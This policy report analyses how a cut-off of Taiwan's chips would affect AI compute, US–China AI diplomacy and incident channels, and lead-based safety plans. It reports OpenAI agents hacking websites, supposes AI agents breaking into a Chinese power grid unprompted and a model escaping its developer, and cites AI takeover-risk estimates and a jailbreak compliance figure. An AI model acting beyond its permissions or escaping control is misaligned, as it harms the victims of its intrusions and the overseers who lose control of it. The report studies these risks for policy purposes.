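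A larger reserve of compute lies outside the leading developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's median estimates. That was under 40 per cent of the compute then running. Other businesses, universities and governments used the rest, along with Google's and Meta's ordinary products. If the leading developers outbid these users, or a government requisitioned their chips, frontier research could keep growing for a year or so while the world's total compute stayed flat. Everyone else would get slower or more expensive services.

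A cut-off in 2027 would also leave several American developers with enough compute to keep training very capable models. With 1 million H100-equivalents, a company could carry out dozens of training runs at the same time, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Research without new chips

AI also improves through better algorithms, meaning training methods and model designs that get more capability out of the same hardware. Engineers can keep existing chips running more of the time, too. Both kinds of work can continue during a blockade, so the effect of a cut-off on AI progress depends on whether algorithms can keep improving while the amount of compute stays the same.

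*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model to estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a human needs to do the task.

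Their argument starts from two trends at OpenAI, where both time horizon and compute grew at a steady exponential rate up to 2025. They then make two assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute, and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Under these assumptions, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of total compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

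Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability come mainly from compute. In both families, ten times the training compute made the time horizon a little under three times as long, though the rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

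They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The same milestone at 80 per cent reliability comes seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If returns to compute diminish, and there were hints of this in the largest models, even the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

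The calendar dates are outdated. Whitfill and colleagues assumed a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. That acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the theory, unless the compute behind the leading models grew correspondingly faster. The ratio between compute growth and progress is more useful than the dates.

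A war over Taiwan would cause a far sharper slowdown than the one in their forecast. In the table above, compute grows by 7.5 per cent in the first year of a war, instead of 150 per cent. Measured in doublings, that is about 8 per cent of normal growth, so the time horizon would eventually lengthen at about 8 per cent of its former pace. The slowdown would be gradual, because in the model a fixed number of chips still produces new algorithms, though each year's proportional gain is smaller than the last.

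### Does better software need more chips?

The prediction of a near-stall depends on the assumption that compute, not people, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues call this contestable. Some evidence supports the assumption, since Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends on researchers as well as chips. They used an estimate that labour has twice the weight of compute in finding new algorithms, and assumed that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Because the formula is linear, ending compute growth altogether would cut time-horizon growth by about 90 per cent, so progress would still nearly stall.

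But that version counts human staff. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, the effective workforce could expand much faster than 1.6-fold a year. If it tripled each year, progress would continue at about a quarter of its former pace under the same formula. METR took a similar view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected limits on compute to slow the growth in time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also expected AI to automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

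The most extreme possibility is a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The structure of Whitfill and colleagues' model rules this out, and they say the model holds only until such a process begins. If the process had begun before a war, losing Taiwan might not stop the leading developer's progress.

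Even then chips would matter, because the AI systems doing research would run on them. A company with twice as many chips could run twice as many copies or twice as many experiments. The timing of a crisis therefore matters a lot. A war in 2027, before AI can do research with little human help, would probably slow progress by years. A war a few years later might slow it much less, and would leave the advantage with whoever already had the most compute.

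### American and Chinese compute

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If these shares hold for the world's 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the United States will have about 36 million and China about 5 million, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

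Much of China's share came from abroad. Before the United States tightened its export controls, Chinese companies legally bought reduced versions of Nvidia's chips, and smugglers brought in the full versions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a third of China's total, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

China's AI chipmakers produce far less than America's suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is much weaker, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia's. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each about a quarter as fast as Nvidia's H100.

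Even Huawei's chips have not been fully Chinese. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Korea. Huawei had stockpiled both, and Epoch AI projects that the stockpile will run out during 2026. About 430,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips rely on the remaining Korean memory and on memory smuggled in 2025.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes the dies for Huawei's newer chips. US controls keep it from buying the best lithography machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Memory is the tighter limit. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei avoids this limit for half its 2026 chips by using slower memory, which suits one stage of answering users' requests but is poor for training.

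Chinese developers therefore prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives software as part of the reason, since the programming tools for Chinese chips have more bugs and worse documentation than Nvidia's. In a cut-off, Chinese companies would probably keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to serve their users.

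### How the ratio would change

After a cut-off, the US chip total would almost stop growing, since nearly all new US chips come through Taiwan. China would lose its smuggled and imported chips but keep Huawei's, so its total would keep rising, though from a much lower base.

Suppose that after the cut-off the United States obtains *a* million H100-equivalents a year and China *b* million, both constant. After *t* years the ratio between them is

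(36 + a × t) / (5 + b × t)

At the start this is 7.2, the ratio of what each country already had. As *t* grows, the old chips matter less and the ratio approaches *a/b*, the ratio of what each still produces. If chips last equally long in both countries, the ratio reaches *a/b* once the last pre-war chip stops working.

| Yearly supply after the cut-off (millions) | Ratio after 3 years | Ratio after 10 years, if no chip failed | Ratio once all pre-war chips have worn out |
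|---|---|---|---|
| US 10, China 1 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10 |
| US 3, China 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3 |
| US 1, China 1 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1 |
| US 3, China 3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

One million chips a year is a reasonable guess for China's supply over the next few years, given Huawei's current output and its shortage of memory. For the United States, three million is in line with the war column of the earlier table. US supply could be one million or less until someone outside Taiwan can package chips in quantity, and ten million once several American and Korean plants are running. China's supply could also fall, because SMIC uses foreign machines that need spare parts, and a war would probably end those deliveries.

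After three years the United States is ahead in every row, usually by a wide margin, because it already has so many chips. In later years the balance depends on whether American packaging and memory supply recover before the old chips fail. A short blockade changes little. If American supply stopped for nine months while Huawei kept producing, the ratio would fall from about 7.2 to 6.3 and then rise again.

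US export policy before a crisis could change the ratio about as much as the first years of a war. The United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Adding them to China's 5 million would cut the ratio to about 4.5.

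### A model in which the American lead vanishes

A forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, is much more pessimistic about the United States. It uses the compute figures of the fictional companies in *AI 2027* to estimate when China's DeepCent would catch up with America's OpenBrain if an invasion destroyed Taiwan's factories in March or November 2026. No invasion has happened, but we can still judge the model by its assumptions.

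OpenBrain starts in May 2025 with about nine times DeepCent's compute, but its compute grows about 3.4-fold a year while DeepCent's grows fivefold. The invasion cuts the flow of new chips to OpenBrain by a factor of 12 to 18. The US government then gives OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. China merges its companies in the same way in May 2026.

The author models the effect of compute on AI progress in two ways. In the first, progress depends on the square root of compute, so extra chips bring diminishing returns. The United States then keeps its lead unless China steals an American model, in which case the lead shrinks to three months if the invasion comes in March and eight months if it comes in November. In the second, progress is proportional to compute, as it might be once AI systems do the research themselves. The two companies then draw level about three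 years after a March invasion, or about three and a half years after a November one. The author concludes that the Americans would no longer have a large enough lead to slow down and make their AI safe.

The result depends on treating the two countries unequally. The post says an invasion would limit both to domestic chips, but the simulation code reduces only OpenBrain's supply, while DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. On Epoch AI's figures, fivefold growth would require China to add 20 million H100-equivalents to its 5 million in one year, and Huawei makes fewer than a million. By the post's numbers, OpenBrain has about five times DeepCent's compute at the time of a November invasion. If the code also cut China's supply, the ratio would stay near that level for years.

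Other analysts think the United States would keep its advantage, but most of them assume that Taiwan keeps producing chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute will decide the race, and that TSMC lies within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. That dependence gives Washington a say in where TSMC sells, but it would not help if the fabs were destroyed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that even if Chinese models match American ones on tests, the United States owns far more chips to run its models on. This argument holds up better, because the United States would still have those chips after an invasion.

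On present figures, a war would slowly erode the American advantage in compute, which would vanish only after at least several years of failed rebuilding. The American lead in capability could shrink in the meantime. If a lack of chips stalled progress at the frontier, Chinese companies could still copy published methods or steal models, and would find it easier to catch up.

### The economic shock

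Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output. That would be a bigger shock than the Covid-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. War is the worst of the five scenarios it considers, and the most favourable is improved relations between China and Taiwan.

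Its 2024 predecessor, Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, explains the method. The economists added up the effects of lost chips, trade barriers and falls in financial markets. They traced the lost chips using 2018 trade data on the industries that buy them, such as electronics and machinery. The data predate the AI boom, so they probably understate how much the economy now depends on AI chips.

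*The Strait Truth*, an anonymous newsletter and a weak source, reports that Bloomberg put the cost of a blockade at 5 per cent of world output, about half the cost of a war. Rhodium Group, a research firm, explains that all such estimates are rough because much of the data on chip supply chains is private and economists find it hard to model how one shortage causes another. Rhodium expects the disruption to be immediate and hard to reverse, even without any fighting.

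China would probably suffer more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply. Chinese factories put huge numbers of ordinary imported chips into phones, cars and appliances. This is consistent with the finding that Chinese AI depends less on Taiwan, because the country's AI data centres have already had to manage with fewer foreign chips.

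In the first months of a cut-off, the shortage of chips would hold back AI investment before a market crash did, because companies cannot spend money on chips that nobody can deliver. Money would matter once production could restart, because somebody would have to pay for new fabs and data centres during a slump. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep building at that rate, they must borrow or draw on savings, and lenders would be scarce after a war had begun.

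Governments might step in, as they would have military reasons to keep AI companies and chipmakers in business. If they did not, a crash would redistribute the existing chips. Those five companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent most of it. With no new chips coming, rents would rise just as investors became unwilling to cover them. Developers that rent could then lose compute to the companies that own it.

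## How US–China official contact breaks down, and what survives

In late 2026 Washington and Beijing were talking more often than they had in years, and they had just agreed to create official channels for AI. But those channels were only partly built, and Beijing has repeatedly suspended older ones over Taiwan.

### The channels in late 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant it as reassurance, but it also suggests that good relations depend on both leaders staying in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

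Trade officials have the busiest channel. The two governments agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing ten days later, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments extended it only to 10 January 2027.

The two militaries talk mainly about avoiding accidents. On 18–20 November, while Trump was in China for the Shenzhen summit, officers from both sides met in Shanghai and reviewed how well their crews had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026)).

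The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no decisions or joint statement (China-US Focus, 2024), and the Biden administration never held a second meeting. The Trump administration held its first AI session in September 2026, as part of the trade talks that preceded Xi's visit to Washington, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

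The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had confirmed a second session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri described it as upcoming in a Caixin opinion piece on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Both articles were published before the scheduled date, so neither shows whether the session took place.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI in national security for seven years, according to Brookings (2026), so it continued through the suspensions of 2022 and 2023. Another unofficial group on the digital economy agreed in October 2025 that AI poses systemic risks no country can address alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). Participants in such talks can test ideas and explain their governments' thinking,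 but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

### The September agreement in two versions

The White House and China's Foreign Ministry each published an account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Washington. The White House's is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry's is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

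| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", presented as a term both leaders agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated talks that include Russia | No mention |
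| Basis of the relationship | "Respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same |

The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The difference over the name matters little for safety, but the shared phrase in the last row matters more. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the added word, "respect", includes respect for each other's territorial integrity and core interests (Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese-produced supplement). Beijing regards Taiwan as the first of its core interests.

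Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called dialogue on AI "integral" to this relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So if Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing could say that the United States had broken the terms of the two countries' AI dialogue. Washington would probably disagree, since it has not accepted Wang's definition.

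### An incident channel without incidents

Neither government's text defines an AI incident. American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In a speech before the Shenzhen trip, Bessent still listed a direct channel among the goals of the talks (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). As of mid-November, the two sides had agreed to build a channel but had not announced a working one.

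If AI agents developed by an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network without being told to, Beijing would see an attack from American servers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised a similar case after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into websites. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

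An incident line would help only if the person answering it knew what had happened and had permission to say so. In the same Straits Times article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the November session to settle which events a government must report, how soon, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

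### What the leaders said about military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)).

The first half of his account covers every military decision, down to an air-defence system choosing a target, but the second covers only major actions. He did not define "major" or explain what counts as involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may not exercise much judgement.

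VOA reported that neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding is broader, but it is weaker because Beijing could deny that Xi agreed to Bessent's version without contradicting anything it has published.

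### How contact has failed before

Four episodes since 2001 show what a breakdown of talks looks like in practice.

| Date | Trigger | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | Chinese officials did not answer American calls for hours; Washington later cut back military exchanges | China freed the crew after 11 days; annual defence talks resumed after 20 months |
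| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Three military channels, climate talks and four kinds of law-enforcement cooperation | Climate talks after about 3 months; defence policy talks after 17 |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call; the US secretary of state had already postponed a trip | The secretary of state visited after 4 months; defence ministers spoke after 14 |
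| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | Talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation | Not among the results China listed in September 2026 |

In 2001 an American military plane and a Chinese fighter collided. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but they didn't take his calls. A common explanation is that nobody in Beijing dared to speak before the leadership had settled on a position. A direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but it evidently didn't help. The two governments took public positions before they had compared accounts of the collision, which made it harder for either to back down.

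The 2023 refusal was more deliberate. The Pentagon asked for a secure call between defence ministers right after it shot down the balloon. Beijing declined, and later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Over the next eight days American fighters shot down three more objects, which President Biden said were most likely private or scientific craft. A call might not have prevented those shootdowns, but it could have given the Pentagon China's explanation of the balloon during a week when officials were unsure what they were looking at.

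The harm done by the 2022 suspension is hard to measure. Beijing cancelled several channels, including the maritime safety talks, the same ones that met in Shanghai in November 2026. In June 2023, with those talks still suspended, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, about 140 metres away. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That count begins almost a year before the suspension, so the suspension can't explain all of the intercepts. But while the talks were suspended, officers from the two sides had no regular meeting at which to discuss such incidents.

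The 2024 suspension has lasted longest. American and Chinese officials held one round of arms-control consultations, in November 2023, before Beijing called off plans for a second. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear stockpile grew from about 500 warheads in 2023 to more than 600 in 2024. Further talks might not have slowed this growth, but they would have given American officials a chance to ask about its purpose.

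### What the Cold War adds

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline because messages had taken too long during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It carried text by teleprinter, not voice calls. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used it to explain the movements of its warships in the Mediterranean.

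Unlike a phone call, a written message arrives whether or not the other government is ready to talk, and its leaders can consult before replying. The failed calls of 2001 and 2023 both needed a Chinese official willing to pick up.

Arms-control talks were easier to stop. In August 1968 President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce a trip to the Soviet Union to open talks on limiting strategic weapons. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia the night before the announcement, and he cancelled it. The talks began in Helsinki in November 1969, about 15 months late. In that time the United States kept testing missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It began to deploy them in 1970, and the 1972 agreement between the two countries did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. Some historians think an earlier start could have led to a ban, but this is far from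 certain because military planners on both sides wanted the weapons.

A similar delay would matter more for AI. At METR's 89-day doubling time, AI's time horizon would double five times in 15 months, and officials would be discussing very different systems when talks resumed.

The hotline stayed open throughout the 1968 crisis. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Simple warnings continued when negotiation stopped, probably because each side feared what the other might do without them.

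### Why Beijing hangs up

Beijing tends to treat contact as something the United States wants. Refusing it has few drawbacks for China, causes no immediate harm and is easy to reverse, so it is a convenient way to protest over Taiwan. Beijing did this long before Pelosi's visit. In 2010 it suspended military exchanges over a $6.4 billion arms package for Taiwan, and the American defence secretary did not visit China until a year later.

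The two governments also disagree about what crisis channels are for. American officials see them as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad. Some Chinese analysts compare them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, because the channels make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. On that view, the lack of contact is useful because an American commander who can't be sure of getting through should be more careful.

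This is a problem for AI because the US and China would most need to explain a strange cyber incident to each other during a dispute over Taiwan, when both would be watching for an attack. Beijing is also most likely to have suspended contact then.

But Beijing doesn't always cut contact. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held a large exercise around the island, yet Xi received Trump in Beijing five months later. The $14 billion package may be a bigger test. The White House was still holding it back in September, and the Heritage Foundation (2026) expected China to press for continued delay. Some of the calm of 2026 may therefore depend on that delay.

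Beijing also suspends contact selectively. The measures it announced after Pelosi's visit did not suspend economic talks, and the US Treasury secretary met China's vice premier five months later. It suspended arms-control talks in 2024, but senior military officers from the two countries spoke within weeks.

That pattern may help the AI dialogue, which began inside the trade talks under the Treasury secretary. If Beijing retaliates over Taiwan as it did in 2022, it would probably close military lines first and trade talks last. But a trade dispute could then interrupt the AI talks, and American chip export rules already irritate Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, thinks the rhetoric that accompanies tighter controls would make technical safety talks harder. The incident channel would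 be of limited use if it reached only economic officials, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies would handle an AI system that seemed to be attacking a power grid.

### Ways to protect the AI channels

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both governments' key agencies meet often, without bargaining. Such meetings are less useful as leverage if neither side makes concessions in return for help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who already know each other can more easily tell an honest warning from a trick.

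The main reason to doubt that AI talks would survive a crisis is that Beijing suspended climate talks in 2022, even though they dealt with a shared danger and the envoys knew each other well. Beijing could do so partly because a few months without climate talks caused no visible harm. An AI incident could do damage within hours, which gives both governments more reason to keep a warning line open, though perhaps not to continue the meetings that make it useful.

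Other proposals would limit the channel to dangers that neither side wants. One expert's list, reported by China Daily, includes AI-enabled cybercrime, attacks by non-state groups, safety testing and the protection of critical infrastructure. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Beijing has reason to value such cooperation because each country is exposed to misuse of the other's models. American models have found security flaws that experts missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon be able to do the same.

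But even a narrow channel requires governments to reveal things they usually hide. To warn Beijing that a model had escaped, Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost control of it, and might have to describe what the model could do. Chinese officials would face the same problem. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom aisafetychina quotes, makes reciprocity her first principle for cooperation, including in reporting safety incidents. Reciprocity is fair, but if one government stops reporting, the other has a reason to stop too.

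A binding duty to notify would go further. The 1971 American–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, for example, requires each side to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised launch that could risk nuclear war. An AI version could require a short written notice within a fixed time, with no meeting or phone call, and both governments would keep sending these notices even if they had suspended all other contact.

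A rule can't force a government to send the notice, and defining a reportable incident would be harder than in 1971, since an AI incident may be harder to recognise than a nuclear accident. A reporting rule would also be politically difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A duty to report accidents need not amount to global governance, but opponents could present it that way.

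Better equipment would help least, because the telephones worked in 2001 and 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and his colleagues work, runs a project called CATALINK to build a communications system that would keep working in a conflict. That system would be valuable if a war damaged cables and satellites.

Unofficial talks would probably survive a suspension of official contact, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did, and could carry ideas for restarting official talks. They would be too slow for responding to an incident, but companies might act faster than the governments. An American developer that discovered its AI agents in a Chinese network could contact the victim directly, if its lawyers and Washington allowed it, without waiting for the two governments to resume contact. The message would carry less weight than one from the US government, and Beijing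 might not believe it.

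## Plans that rely on a lead, and company safety programmes

Of the three kinds of plan, those that rely on a lead depend least on diplomacy and most on chips. A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival can pause work on making its systems more capable, spend six months finding and fixing dangerous faults, and still be ahead when it resumes. If its lead were only two weeks, it would be overtaken, perhaps by a company that cares less about safety.

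These plans rely on export controls because most of the lead comes from chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the case for controls at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The cost of building a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, but whoever spends more at any given time still gets the better model, so a country short of chips would not necessarily catch up as costs fall. Amodei concluded that keeping China from billion-dollar training runs becomes more important as a billion dollars buys a better model.

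### The case for staying ahead

Amodei's best-known proposal is in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to the commentary *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he wants an informal coalition of democracies, working closely with private AI companies, to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would control the supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny authoritarian states chips and the machines that make them. It would also offer those states a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing. In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he added that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, a limit The Decoder describes as his central demand.

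The supply chain in this proposal runs through Taiwan, the place China could most easily cut off. The Carnegie Endowment made a related argument in June 2026, that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition pooling land, power stations, capital and supply chains would be more resilient. This is convincing for electricity and money, where one member can make up for another's shortage, but much less so for advanced chips, because no other member has a company that could replace TSMC.

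Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more forceful case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

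Aschenbrenner also relies on the lead for safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could "cash in" part of that margin, for instance by delaying for six months at the most dangerous stage or by moving much of its compute to safety research. He expects that with a lead of only two months it would race without any margin. Once China could see that it had lost, Washington would offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He calls the hope of an earlier treaty "fanciful", because a few months gained by cheating could decide the contest.

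Aschenbrenner noted that forecasts of human-level AI and of China's readiness to invade Taiwan both pointed to about 2027. He compared the island's role to that of Berlin in 1960 if it had held most of the world's uranium. He thought there was a real chance that the last stage of the race would take place during a world war. "Then all bets are off," he wrote, and the chapter ends there. He states the premise openly, which few others do, but the chapter doesn't offer a plan for the case where it fails.

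Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most recent full statement of the strategy. It puts American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argues that tighter export controls, and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper describes two versions of 2028 that differ in whether Washington takes these steps.

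Anthropic also argues that a close race would hurt safety, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence that China's developers are less careful, the paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These are fair reasons for wanting a lead, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

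The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that a race by a democratic coalition is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. One weak point is the length of the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo believes that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, is probably solvable "but not in three months", according to a summary of his 2026 interview (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). If he is right, many leads that would be comfortable in business are too short to help much with safety.

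### Plans A to D

How long a lead needs to be depends on who is willing to use it to reduce misalignment risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will. The last column of the table lists the conditions whose loss in a crisis would hurt each plan most, which is this report's inference from Greenblatt's descriptions.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Who has to be willing | What a crisis could take away |
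|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Several governments, in close cooperation | Working contact, for a decade |
| B | 1 to 3 years | The US government, which secures a lead and uses it for safety | A government free to think about safety |
| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading AI company | The company's right to decide, and its compute |
| D | Whatever a small internal team can manage | A few staff with a limited share of compute | That share |

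Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort and the priority is to raise political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but their order is hard to dispute. He recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D.

*AI 2040* uses the letters a little differently. Its Plan B is to sabotage China, Plan C is to use some of the lead for safety, and Plan D is to race at full speed, according to the Japanese site TIMEWELL. There is also a Plan S, an indefinite halt.

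*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough working notes on how a company would carry out Plan C. The notes assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders would accept a costly slowdown of several months. The company keeps improving its AI until the system can take over AI research, including safety research, and then pauses. It pauses this late because a more capable AI can do more safety work during the pause.

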